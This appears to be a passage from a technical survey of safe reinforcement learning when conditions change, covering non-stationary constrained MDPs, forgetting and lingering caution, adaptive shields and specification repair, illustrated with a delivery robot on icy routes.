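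An endless series of tests may not be worthwhile even when a single test is, as Cohen and colleagues showed for agents that never stop exploring. If each test had a 5% chance of wrecking the delivery robot, the robot would have a 36% chance of surviving 20 tests.

The robot may get evidence without risking a fall. Suppose a thermometer reading raised the estimated chance of a thaw from 20% to 90%. Under the original assumptions, the ten-trip test would then be worthwhile as long as the penalty for a fall was less than about 11,700.

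## What happens to constrained agents when conditions change

When conditions change, a constrained agent can keep avoiding a danger that has gone, or it can adapt and forget a danger that later returns. Theorists have proved limits on the total loss these mistakes can cause over a long run, while experiments have mostly studied forgetting.

### Non-stationary CMDPs

The tasks in a non-stationary CMDP can differ in everything except their states and actions. In Coursey and colleagues' definition, an agent on task $\tau$ should solve

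$$\max_{\pi} J^{(\tau)}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} J_C^{(\kappa)}(\pi) \le d^{(\kappa)} & \text{for the current task and every earlier one} \\ J^{(\kappa)}(\pi) \ge J^{(\kappa)}(\pi^*_\kappa) - \epsilon & \text{for every earlier task} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi^*_\kappa$ is the optimal policy for task $\kappa$. The first condition keeps the old budgets in force. The second limits forgetting, because the agent may lose at most $\epsilon$ of the reward it could once earn on an old task.

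These conditions can contradict each other. Suppose the delivery robot learns in summer, then in winter, and has no thermometer to tell the seasons apart. The winter budget allows one short trip in six, and following that policy in summer would earn 6.67 per trip. The second condition requires at least $10 - \epsilon$ in summer, so no policy satisfies both conditions unless $\epsilon$ is at least 3.33. A robot with a thermometer could satisfy both at $\epsilon = 0$.

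The old budgets also never expire. If the owner installed heated paving and the short route never iced over again, a robot that could not detect the heating would still be allowed to take that route on only one trip in six. The definition therefore suits recurring hazards, but it requires permanent caution even after some hazards have gone for good.

### Bounds on regret and violation

Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, use a version in which the agent has to do well only under current conditions, which can change after every episode. Over $K$ episodes, they measure

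$$\text{regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_k(\pi^*_k) - J_k(\pi_k)\big], \qquad \text{violation} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_{C,k}(\pi_k) - d_k\big]\Big)$$

where $\pi^*_k$ is the best policy that obeys the budget in episode $k$. A robot that keeps to the long route adds 4 to its regret on every summer trip. Safe episodes offset unsafe ones in the violation total. After 100 short trips in winter, the robot would be 25 falls over budget on average, and 500 long trips would bring the total back to zero.

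The bounds depend on the total variation $B$, which is the sum of the changes in the environment and the best policy from each episode to the next. For the robot, a thaw adds 0.29 for the change in the risk of a fall and 1.67 for the change in the best policy, or about 2 in total. A freeze adds the same amount, so the effect on the bounds is the same whether a danger ends or returns.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, one of Ding and Lavaei's results bounds both regret and violation, with high probability, by

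$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\xi}\,|S|^{2/3}\,|A|^{1/3}\,H^{5/2}\,B^{1/3}\,K^{2/3}\right)$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the number of steps per episode, and $\tilde{O}$ omits constant and logarithmic factors. In every episode, there must be a policy that stays at least $\xi$ below the budget, and the designer must know $\xi$. The robot's long route gives $\xi = 0.05$.

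If $B$ stays fixed, the bound on the average loss per episode shrinks as $K^{-1/3}$, so halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes. If the seasons keep changing, $B$ grows in proportion to $K$, and the bound no longer shrinks. A better proof could not remove this problem in general. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) shows, for a related problem without these constraints, that when variation grows in proportion to time, so does every method's worst-case regret. But the worst case assumes no pattern in the changes, so a robot that learned the seasonal pattern could do better.

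The bound is also very loose for practical run lengths. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps per episode, and $\xi = B = 1$, it exceeds the largest possible regret until about 1.3 billion episodes, even if the hidden constant is only 1. The algorithm may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

### Restarts and fading data

Ding and Lavaei's algorithm is a Lagrangian method that periodically discards old data when estimating rewards and costs. Every $L$ episodes, it also resets its policy to choosing actions uniformly at random. In the setting above, $L = (K/B)^{2/3}$, so if one thaw were expected in 1,000 trips, the robot would reset its policy about every 64 trips.

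Restarts are a crude way to correct the hot stove effect. Immediately after a restart, the robot takes the short route half the time, so in July it soon discovers that the ice has gone. In January, it averages 0.15 falls per trip, three times the budget, until it relearns caution. The restarts happen on schedule, whether or not the possible gain justifies the falls.

In *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) reduce the violation bound to zero by making the agent aim for a stricter limit than the real one. The safety margin is proportional to $B^{1/3}/K^{1/5}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ measures how much the environment changes and $K$ is the number of episodes. The agent is therefore deliberately over-conservative, and more so when the environment changes more. The margin shrinks as the number of episodes grows, but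 halving it takes about 32 times as many.

Zero violation again refers to the total, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. It also holds only for very large $K$. Taken literally, the theorem's condition requires around $10^{37}$ episodes even for a problem with one state, two actions, one step per episode and $B = 1$. The practical evidence comes from a small simulated grid world, where Wei and colleagues report that their algorithm met the constraint as conditions varied, while an algorithm for fixed CMDPs and one for unconstrained changing environments did not.

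The designer usually doesn't know $B$ in advance. Wei and colleagues therefore try several guesses, each for a stretch of episodes, and favour those that earned high reward without breaking the constraint. The regret bound then grows as $K^{8/9}$ instead of $K^{4/5}$. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) proves bounds that need no such tuning, but for bandits, which are decision problems without changing states. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) uses a stricter measure of violation that adds up only the excesses, so safe episodes cannot cancel unsafe ones.

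The problem is harder when an agent has a single allowance for the whole run. *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (2022) gives an example in which an agent has one useful action and can take it on only half of the steps. The action may become more valuable after the agent has used its allowance, or less valuable while the agent is saving it. Either choice can lose reward in proportion to the length of the run, even when the total variation is small. A robot that is allowed a fixed number of falls per year therefore can't know in January whether it is being too cautious.

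An agent can gradually reduce the weight it gives old data instead of discarding it all at once. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) analyses this approach for problems without safety constraints. With a total variation of 1 over 10,000 steps, its formula gives a discount factor of 0.99, so data from 100 episodes ago have 37% of their original weight.

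As old data lose influence, an over-cautious agent becomes less cautious only if it treats uncertainty as a reason to try an action. The methods of Ding and Lavaei and of Wei and colleagues do this by adding bonuses to their estimates of reward and safety. At each restart, Wei and colleagues' algorithm assumes that every action has the highest possible reward and safety. TVSafeOpt instead assumes the worst about uncertain actions, so the set it certifies as safe shrinks as its data age.

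### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

Coursey and colleagues tested eight algorithms on three simulated robots, with five random seeds for each algorithm. All the changes were abrupt, and algorithms that required a signal when the task changed received one.

- **Cheetah.** A two-legged robot earns reward for running forwards and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps, it loses its front or back leg or gets it back, over a sequence of eight tasks.
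- **Ant.** A four-legged robot follows the same sequence with a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second, losing its two front or two back legs.
- **Arm.** A robotic arm learns to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeats the sequence. Each task lasts two million steps. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, or 90 if it is lying flat.

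The definition of safety stayed the same throughout. No hazard disappeared for good, and no budget changed.

The tests included PPO without a constraint, CPO, and Lagrangian versions of PPO with and without PID control. The other four algorithms try to reduce forgetting. Experience replay trains PPO on an equal mix of old and new data. The remaining three use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to network weights that mattered on earlier tasks. After each task $A$, EWC saves the weights $\theta^*_A$ and later adds a penalty to the training loss:

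$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. $F_i$ measures how strongly weight $i$ affected the agent's choices on the old task. To estimate it, the algorithm computes how steeply the log-probability of each chosen action changes with the weight, using recorded steps from that task, and averages the squares of those slopes. With $\lambda = 10$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss if $F_i = 2$, but only 0.001 if $F_i = 0.02$. The network can therefore still learn by changing weights that had little effect on its choices in the old task.

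EWC protects old behaviour whether or not it is still useful. If the robot learned in winter to avoid the short route, EWC would make that habit harder to change in summer. Coursey and colleagues note that networks trained with EWC gradually lose the capacity to learn new tasks, a form of plasticity loss.

Two proposed variants of EWC take cost into account. Safe EWC trains on the reward minus five times the cost. Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) leaves the reward alone but divides each recorded step's contribution to $F_i$ by one plus its cost. A step with the mug lying flat counts 1/91 as much as a safe one, so the network can more easily overwrite behaviour that caused violations.

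Each cell in the table gives average reward (or success rate for the arm), forgetting and total cost. Forgetting is the drop in performance when the agent returns to a task, as a fraction of what it gained by learning that task. Experience replay ran out of memory on the ant and the arm.

| | Cheetah | Ant | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 / 0.24 / 7,370 | 3,282 / 0.02 / 9,180 | 0.89 / 0.44 / 112,000 |
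| CPO | 1,536 / 0.59 / 496 | 2,709 / 0.30 / 886 | 0.85 / 0.56 / 68,800 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 / 0.28 / 831 | 2,676 / 0.00 / 1,010 | 0.12 / 0.03 / 55,800 |
| PPO with PID control | 1,488 / 0.24 / 577 | 2,689 / 0.01 / 801 | 0.01 / −0.62 / 18,100 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 / 0.24 / 6,420 | 3,645 / 0.01 / 11,100 | 0.88 / 0.37 / 130,000 |
| Experience replay | 505 / 0.17 / 667 | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 / 0.18 / 393 | 2,690 / 0.05 / 312 | 0.14 / 0.07 / 25,000 |
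| CF-EWC | 2,067 / 0.22 / 6,290 | 3,740 / 0.01 / 11,200 | 0.79 / 0.51 / 126,000 |

Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both running robots and earned about as much reward as the other constrained methods. Its lower cost may reflect a stricter rule, since it penalises every unit of cost, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods allow a cost of 25. The study did not include a version of PPO with the same penalty but without EWC, so it is unclear how much EWC contributed. Adding EWC alone to PPO did not reduce forgetting on the cheetah.

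CF-EWC had nearly the same total cost as PPO with EWC on every robot. Making unsafe behaviour easier to overwrite has little effect if the reward still favours it.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to Safe EWC's training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. They report much worse safety and suggest that the cost term was too weak. But the reported results match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit. This could be a copying error. It would also happen if the code added the recorded cost as a constant, because a term that doesn't depend on the network's weights can't affect their updates.

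### What the arm's low success rates mean

The two Lagrangian agents completed 12% and 1% of the arm tasks, while unconstrained PPO completed 89%. These results are poor evidence that caution outlasts a danger, even though they look like severe over-conservatism. Closing the tap was the first task in the sequence, and the PID agent never succeeded at it on either visit, so it was failing before any conditions changed.

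The cost limit may have made the tasks too hard. Coursey and colleagues took the limit of 25 from the cheetah benchmark and reasoned that a tilt of 25 degrees was acceptable. But their formal definition applies the limit to the total cost over an episode, which lasts 500 steps on the arm. Ignoring discounting, a mug tilted by one degree for 25 steps would reach the limit, and knocking it flat would exceed the limit in a single step.

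Tuning may have made this worse. The researchers chose settings for the constrained methods by final reward minus final cost in short runs on the first task. A mug that lies flat for a whole episode adds 45,000 to the cost, so an arm that hardly moves could score higher than one that does the task.

Similar failures also occur when conditions don't change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied the same cost limit of 20 to every Safety-Gymnasium task it used, and returns on the pushing and button tasks fell to near zero for all methods. Kanwar and colleagues saw CPO avoid the part of a driving task that contained the hazards.

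The tradeoff between safety and task success can't explain all of these results, however. PPO pushed the button every time, at a total cost of about 4,300. The PID agent succeeded only 3% of the time and was no safer, with a cost of about 4,800. PPO-Lagrangian succeeded 28% of the time, with a cost of about 122,000. An arm that rarely pushes the button but often tips the mug has learned badly rather than become too cautious.

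CPO's total cost on the arm was 39% lower than PPO's, but the whole difference came from the tap task. On each of the other two tasks, CPO's cost was about twice PPO's. All of these comparisons are uncertain because several costs had standard deviations between runs that were larger than their averages. PPO's overall average of 112,000, for example, has a standard deviation of 246,000.

The damaged cheetah gives a slightly better test of lingering caution. Losing a leg makes it hard to exceed the speed limit, so the danger shrinks even though the limit stays the same. PPO's total cost was about 20,000 with both legs, 900 without the front leg and 1,200 without the back leg. An agent that stayed as cautious as before should then earn less reward than PPO. All three constrained methods did earn less without the front leg (876 to 1,038, compared with 1,256 for PPO), but all three earned more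 without the back leg (1,199 to 1,657, compared with 1,089). The results show no consistent sign of leftover caution, though PPO is an imperfect standard because it still broke the speed limit more often.

### Forgetting the constraint

CPO's violations on the arm rose sharply when the task changed from the tap to the button. They rose again when the button task returned. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes.

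The second rise is better evidence of forgetting than the first. When CPO first trained on the button task, it had never learned to reach for the button without hitting the mug, so it had no such skill to forget. By the second time, it had already trained on that task for two million steps. Safe EWC showed no such spikes, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, and it may have seldom disturbed the mug because the arm seldom reached its target.

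On the cheetah and the ant, CPO also forgot more about how to earn reward than any other method. An earlier study by the same group, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), likewise found that CPO forgot more than PPO with EWC. The constraint may not be the cause, because the two Lagrangian methods forgot about as little as unconstrained PPO on both robots. CPO uses a different underlying algorithm, and in the 2026 study its learning rate was more than three times as high.

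An agent can forget a danger even if nothing around it changes. In *Trial without Error* (2017), an agent learned the video game Pong while an overseer blocked catastrophic actions. After the agent mastered the game, its probability of attempting such an action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. Making the agent always choose its most likely action did not make these attempts less frequent, but switching off learning did. The researchers conclude that continued training was erasing what the agent had learned about the danger.

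The hot stove effect keeps an agent cautious when the agent stores a separate estimate for each action, because that estimate doesn't change without new data. In a neural network, the same weights affect many situations, so training on other situations can change the estimate without any new evidence about the danger. A deep reinforcement learning agent might therefore lose its caution or keep it too long, depending on how the rest of its training changes those weights.

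### Removing a danger after training

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent under a constraint, then removed the hazard or loosened the budget, and measured how long the excess caution lasted. The closest work moves the hazards instead.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) identifies another reason an agent may adapt slowly. If a network learns the value of the reward minus the penalty as a single number, the old penalty becomes part of its estimates. Suppose the delivery robot learned the value of the winter short route with a penalty of 30 per fall, which gives $10 - 0.3 \times 30 = 1$. If the penalty drops to 5, the correct value is 8.5, but the network still gives 1 until it has relearned the estimate.

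Their method, SafeDSR, keeps the components separate. It learns a vector $M(s,a)$ that summarises the situations the agent expects to pass through after taking action $a$, with later ones counting less. It then estimates future reward and future cost as

$$Q(s,a) = M(s,a)\cdot w_r, \qquad Q_C(s,a) = M(s,a)\cdot w_c$$

and picks the action with the highest $Q - \lambda Q_C$, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. A new price takes effect immediately. If the hazards move, the agent mainly has to relearn the cost weights $w_c$, which it can do by fitting them to observed costs.

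Girstl and colleagues tested this in a simple grid environment where some cells carried a cost, with a budget of 5 and ten random seeds. They report that SafeDSR adapted to a new arrangement of costs within a few interactions, but it still needs data from the places where the costs have changed. The vector $M$ also reflects the routes the agent used to take, so it may need updating too if the best route changes a lot.

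*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) also describes a small test with moving danger zones. After the zones moved, the agent kept training on new examples of safe and unsafe paths, which showed it where the danger now was. The test therefore does not show whether a cautious agent would learn this on its own.

Several methods vary the budget, usually by starting with a loose one and tightening it. *Safety Modulation* (2025) begins training with a multiple of the intended limit and lowers it steadily, so that the agent doesn't settle in a safe region before it has explored enough. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) reports better final performance when training starts with a looser constraint. Starting loose may prevent excessive caution, but it doesn't show whether an agent that is already too cautious would recover under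 a looser limit. Budgeted MDPs, which Girstl and colleagues describe as related work, let the owner change the budget without retraining. They assume that the costs stay the same, so they could accommodate a more tolerant owner but not a change in the costs, such as one caused by a thaw.

A direct test would train one agent through winter and into summer, and compare it with a new agent trained only in summer. If the new agent earned more within the same budget, the difference would measure the caution left over from winter. A third agent could go through the same winter but be required to make some short trips in summer. If it caught up with the new agent, the first agent's problem was a lack of summer data. If it had good summer data and still lagged, loss of plasticity would be a more likely explanation.

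## Constraints that are revised as the agent operates

A shield with a winter model keeps the delivery robot off the short route until someone replaces the model. Some recent methods revise the constraint automatically, either by learning more about a fixed environment or by tracking one that changes. How well a method corrects excessive caution depends on what makes it revise the constraint, whether it can loosen the constraint as well as tighten it, and how it gets evidence about the actions it forbids. Any method that can loosen a constraint can also loosen it by mistake.

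### Intervals that narrow with data

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a shield for an environment whose transition probabilities nobody knows. They try each action many times in a simulator, count how often each next state follows, and turn the counts into Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard kind of confidence interval for a proportion. If a robot completes $n$ trips without a fall, the upper end of the interval for its risk of falling is

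$$1 - (\tau/2)^{1/n}$$

where $1-\tau$ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, 25 trips without a fall give an upper limit of 13.7%, and it takes 72 to bring the limit down to 5%. The guarantee also needs every interval to be right at once, so each one needs a smaller $\tau$. An environment with 100 states and four actions has up to 40,000 transitions, which raises the 72 trips to 279.

The shield assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. It also keeps track of a violation budget $y$, which starts at the highest failure probability the owner accepts. It permits a random choice among actions if

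$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mu}\big[v(s')\big]\Big] \le y$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of transition probabilities that fit the intervals, and $v(s')$ is the budget the agent will have left in the next state $s'$. The value of $v$ is 1 in a state that already breaks the rule. In any other state, it must be at least the risk that would remain if the agent acted as safely as possible from then on.

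For a trip with one fork, this means the share of trips by the short route times the upper limit on their risk must be at most 0.05. After 25 summer trips without a fall, the delivery robot may take the short route on 36% of trips. After 100 trips with one fall, the upper limit is 5.4% and the share rises to 92%. After 1,000 trips with ten falls, the limit is 1.8% and the robot may always take the short route.

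The budget matters when a trip has several risky choices. Suppose there are two shortcuts, each with a risk of at most 3%. If the robot takes the first, it has a budget of about 0.021 left, so it may take the second only 69% of the time. A shield that checked each shortcut separately against a 5% limit would allow both every time, for a total risk of up to 5.9%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe under every model that fits the intervals. With an exact risk calculation and suitable assumptions about the model, the best policy the shield permits also earns as much reward as the best policy that is safe under all those models. The remaining over-conservatism then comes from the width of the intervals, which more data can reduce.

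Their bound on the lost reward can be loose, though, because it depends on how the model's total error over an episode compares with the safety margin of the safest policy. With an error of 0.001 per step, 50 steps and a margin of 0.05, the bound equals the largest possible return, so it is uninformative.

The owner computes this shield before training, and it stays fixed while the agent operates. The owner can get a more permissive shield by collecting more samples and computing it again. The simulator tries every action in every state, which avoids the hot stove effect but takes a lot of data. In one test environment, a 15-by-15 grid with five actions, 20,000 samples per action and state would come to 22.5 million. Sampling alone can't prove that an unseen event is impossible, so the owner has to know which transitions can happen or assume a minimum probability for any that can.

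The experiments used that grid, a media-streaming buffer and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. As the number of samples increased, the shield's reward approached that of a shield with the true probabilities. With too few samples on a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the safety threshold.

### Exploring beyond the shield

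Brorholt and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities while the agent trains, without a simulator in which to test forbidden actions. They assume only that the designer knows which transitions are possible. By default, their method re-estimates the model and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes, whether or not anything unexpected has happened. The new shield can be stricter or looser than the old one.

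The shield permits an action if the worst-case risk of a violation over the next 100 steps is at most 5%, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If no action qualifies, it permits any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available.

A shield like this can stop itself from learning because it blocks untried actions as well as those known to be dangerous. In both cases, the worst-case risk is too high. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and pick a random action from the full set. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

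Under this rule, the delivery robot, which makes one choice per trip, would make a short trip one time in 40. In winter that would cause 0.0075 falls per trip, well within the budget of 0.05. The rule would be unacceptable if a single mistake could destroy the robot. The risk also adds up over long episodes, since an agent that makes 100 choices per episode makes about five of them without protection.

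Pessimism about unfamiliar actions can make an agent less safe. In a simulation where one aircraft had to avoid another, agents with a pessimistic shield sometimes learned riskier policies than agents with an optimistic one, which assumes the best probabilities that fit the intervals. In those cases, the pessimistic agent found an imperfect route early and collected a lot of data on it, which lowered the estimate of the route's worst-case risk. Safer routes that the agent had rarely tried still looked riskier, so the shield kept it on the familiar one.

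More frequent updates didn't reliably help either. In an environment where an ant had to get past a predator, updating the shield every 250 episodes led to an average reward of −10.74 and a 9.7% chance of an unsafe episode, compared with 6.17 and 3.7% when updating it every 1,500 episodes. One possible reason is that, before the first update, every action looks about equally dangerous, so the fallback rule blocks very little and the agent explores widely. An early update may end this exploration before the agent has found a good route.

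### How more data can mislead after a change

Both methods assume that the true probabilities don't change. If they do, the intervals can keep narrowing around a value that was never the true probability.

The record that misled CAP had 90 falls on 300 winter trips and then three on 300 summer trips. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the robot's risk is 25% to 36% after the winter and 13% to 19% once the summer trips are added. The second interval is about half as wide, yet it excludes both the winter risk of 30% and the summer risk of 1%. A shield that used the second interval would allow the short route on about one trip in four, when the robot could safely take it every time.

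The default estimator in Brorholt and colleagues' method has a special rule for new data that conflict with its current interval, but the rule makes little difference here because the old data carry too much weight. If the estimator started with an interval of nearly 0% to 100%, the winter trips would narrow it to 29–32%, and the summer trips would then move it to 15–17%.

If the robot explored the short route on only one trip in 40, the pooled fall rate would not reach 5% until it had made 1,875 summer trips on that route, or 75,000 trips in all. Without the winter data, about 110 short trips with one fall would bring the upper limit below 5%, and the robot would collect those in about 4,400 trips.

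Pooling is more dangerous when conditions get worse. Suppose the robot falls on three of 300 summer trips and then on nine of its first 30 winter trips. The upper limit on its risk rises only to 6.3%, so the shield still allows the short route on about 80% of trips. At the true winter risk, the robot would average 0.24 falls per trip, almost five times the budget.

A method for changing environments therefore has to give old data less weight, as TVSafeOpt does, or notice when its model no longer fits.

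### Margins from recent prediction errors

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies environments where properties such as friction, mass or gravity differ between episodes and the agent can't observe them directly. The shield infers the current dynamics from how the agent moves.

Before training the agent, they train a set of neural networks $g_1, \dots, g_k$ on movements from many episodes. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the networks' outputs:

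$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t)$$

During an episode, the method chooses the weights $b_i$ that best fit the transitions so far. If one network described a dry road and another an icy one, a half-slippery road might get a weight of 0.5 on each. The agent's policy receives the weights as input, so it can adapt without further training.

The method therefore gets evidence about forbidden actions from permitted ones. For example, a car that slides in a gentle turn can predict that it would slide further in a sharp turn beside an obstacle. This works only if both actions depend on the same hidden property, so a delivery robot that takes a long, clear route learns nothing about whether ice remains on the short one.

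To decide whether an action is safe, the shield calculates

$$\text{score}(a) = \nu(\hat{s}_{t+1}) - 2L\,\Gamma_t$$

and permits the action if the score is positive. In this simplified form, $\nu$ measures how far the predicted state is from a violation, $L$ is the most that $\nu$ can change per unit of distance, and $\Gamma_t$ allows for prediction error. The factor of 2 covers errors in the predicted positions of both the agent and the obstacle. If $L = 1$ and an action should leave a car 0.3 metres outside a danger zone, the shield permits it when $\Gamma_t$ is 0.1 and blocks it when $\Gamma_t$ is 0.2.

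The error allowance comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit that the next error will probably not exceed. In its basic form, it sorts the last $n$ errors and takes the one in position

$$\big\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \big\rceil$$

counting up from the smallest, where $\delta$ is the accepted miss rate. Kwon and colleagues set $\delta$ to 2%, so with 100 past errors the limit is the second largest. The method doesn't need to know how the errors are distributed, but it requires that past and future errors be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

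A change in the environment breaks this requirement, and a basic conformal margin adapts much faster when errors grow than when they shrink. Suppose a car makes larger errors on ice than on dry ground, and the method keeps every error. After 1,000 dry steps, the margin would rise to the icy level on the 20th icy step. If the car's first 100 steps were icy instead, it would need 4,949 dry steps before the margin dropped to the dry level. The margin would be too small briefly after a freeze and too large for much longer after a thaw.

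Kwon and colleagues reduce this problem by starting a new set of errors in each episode and by using adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the limit as the agent operates to keep the observed miss rate near $\delta$. The resulting margin can grow or shrink at every step. But the errors all come from actions the agent has taken, and the model may be less accurate for actions the shield has blocked.

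If the shield finds no safe action among those it samples from the policy, it picks the one with the highest score. Otherwise, it picks at random from the safest few. This can make the agent more cautious than necessary, because the shield may replace a safe action with one that is further from danger but earns less reward. A preliminary check limits this effect by letting the agent act without the shield when no hazard is close.

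Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta + \bar{\epsilon}\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the long-run share of steps on which no action passes the test. The proof assumes that the error limits hold at the stated rate and that the shield samples enough actions to find a safe one if it exists. Even with $\bar{\epsilon} = 0$, a $\delta$ of 2% allows 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000. If no action passes on 5% of steps, the bound rises to 6.9%.

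Kwon and colleagues ran experiments with a simulated car and a simpler point robot on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using three random seeds. They drew the hidden parameters from the range 0.3 to 1.7 for training, then tested agents on values as low as 0.15 and as high as 2.5, with more obstacles. They combined the shield with an extra training penalty for actions whose neighbours account for much of the expected future cost. The penalty is zero for any policy that never causes a violation, so it doesn't change which of those policies is best.

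According to Kwon and colleagues, this combination had a better trade-off between return and violations than six established methods, both in training and on the unfamiliar parameters. The other methods received the true hidden parameters as input, while the shielded agents had to infer them. CPO kept violations low in the new conditions but gave up return. The full safety check ran on between 7% and 29% of steps, and the method took 5% to 45% longer per episode than the algorithm without a shield.

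These results show that a shield can adjust to new conditions, but the conditions never changed during an episode. The method also needed a million steps of earlier data from an agent trained with PPO, which would be a problem for a robot that cannot collect such data safely.

### Repairing a broken rule

A shield can also fail when something happens that its designer assumed was impossible. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for rewriting the rules behind the shield when this happens. The rules are written in GR(1), a form of temporal logic, and consist of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the agent must meet as long as those assumptions hold.

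One example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The agent must turn the pump on after the water gets high and turn it off after methane appears, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees.

The repair has several steps:

1. A monitor detects that the environment has broken an assumption and pauses the agent.
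2. A program that learns logical rules weakens the assumption until it fits what happened.
3. Another program checks whether the agent can still meet every guarantee. If so, it builds a new shield.
4. If not, it finds a way the environment could force the agent to break a guarantee. The learning program then weakens the guarantees until the agent can meet them all.

In the mine, the repair drops the assumption that high water and methane never coincide. It then changes the pumping rule so that the agent no longer has to pump after high water if there is methane. The repair could have weakened the methane rule instead, and logic alone doesn't determine which is better. Georgescu and colleagues keep the methane rule because breaking it is highly dangerous.

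A drawback of the new rule is that the water can reach its maximum level while the pump is off. In the experiment, a methane episode lasted four steps on average, which at the highest inflow was long enough for the water to rise from the high-water mark of 10 to the maximum of 18.

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a mine where the original assumption held, then tested them in one where it could fail. The table shows average test results. Compliance is the share of runs that met the repaired rules, and the last column is the share of steps on which the shield replaced the agent's action.

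| | Reward | Compliance | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | −821 | 0% | – |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% | – |
| DQN, no shield | −672 | 0% | – |
| DQN, original shield | −747 | 0% | 40% |
| DQN, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% | 19% |
| CPO | −780 | 1% | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 1% | – |

The fixed controller with repaired rules and the agent with the adaptive shield both complied in every run, but the agent earned 253 more reward. The constraint therefore can't explain that part of the controller's lost reward. The controller pumped only when the rules required it, while the agent could also pump early when electricity was cheap. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had complied during training, but their training never included high water and methane together, and they had no rule for that combination.

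The second test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The original rules assume that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the test, it used two units per step once its supply reached 48. The submarine rises four units per step, so it takes 23 steps to surface from the maximum depth of 92. This would use 23 units of oxygen at the original rate and 46 at the faster rate.

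The adaptive shield never let the oxygen run out in the test, while the original shield failed in every run. The agent with the adaptive shield scored 59 on average, compared with 76 for an agent that had trained with the repaired rules from the start. With only five seeds and standard errors of 20 and 14, this difference could be due to chance.

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also never ran out of oxygen, but they scored only 20 and 22. Even in training, before conditions changed, they scored about 20, compared with 225 for the agent with the adaptive shield. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian were either far too conservative or had failed to learn the game.

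The settings for PPO-Lagrangian may explain part of its low score. Its Lagrange multiplier started at 10. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a cost limit of 0.01, the multiplier could fall by at most 0.001 per update. If it updated once per batch of 20,000 steps, a run of 10 million steps would have only 500 updates, and the multiplier could not fall below 9.5 even if the agent never incurred any cost.

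### Repairs that work in one direction

Specification repair doesn't solve the problem of permanent conservatism, because it responds only when the environment breaks an assumption. If the delivery robot's rules assumed that the short route never iced over, the first ice in January would trigger a repair. The new rules would allow for ice, so a thaw in July would not contradict them or trigger another repair, and the robot would stay on the long route.

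Georgescu and colleagues prove that each repair leaves both the assumptions and the guarantees either unchanged or weaker. Weaker assumptions tend to make the shield stricter, because it has to handle more possible events. Weaker guarantees require less of the agent. In the Seaquest example, the repair removed two of the goals that required the submarine to keep rescuing divers. The procedure has no step that would reverse either kind of change if conditions returned to normal.

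This makes repair useful against hazards that may return, since the agent keeps its new caution. To reverse a repair after a permanent improvement, the owner would need a separate test for whether the original assumption was true again. The repair log makes that easier because it is a readable list of which rules changed and why.

The proof guarantees that the agent can meet the repaired rules, but the repair may have to weaken a safety rule to make that possible. If the submarine had been at maximum depth with 30 units of oxygen when the faster rate began, it could not have surfaced in time, so any rules it could meet would have had to permit it to run out of oxygen. The experiment avoided this problem by starting the faster rate at 48 units, just above the 46 needed to surface from the deepest point.

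### Loosening a constraint too soon

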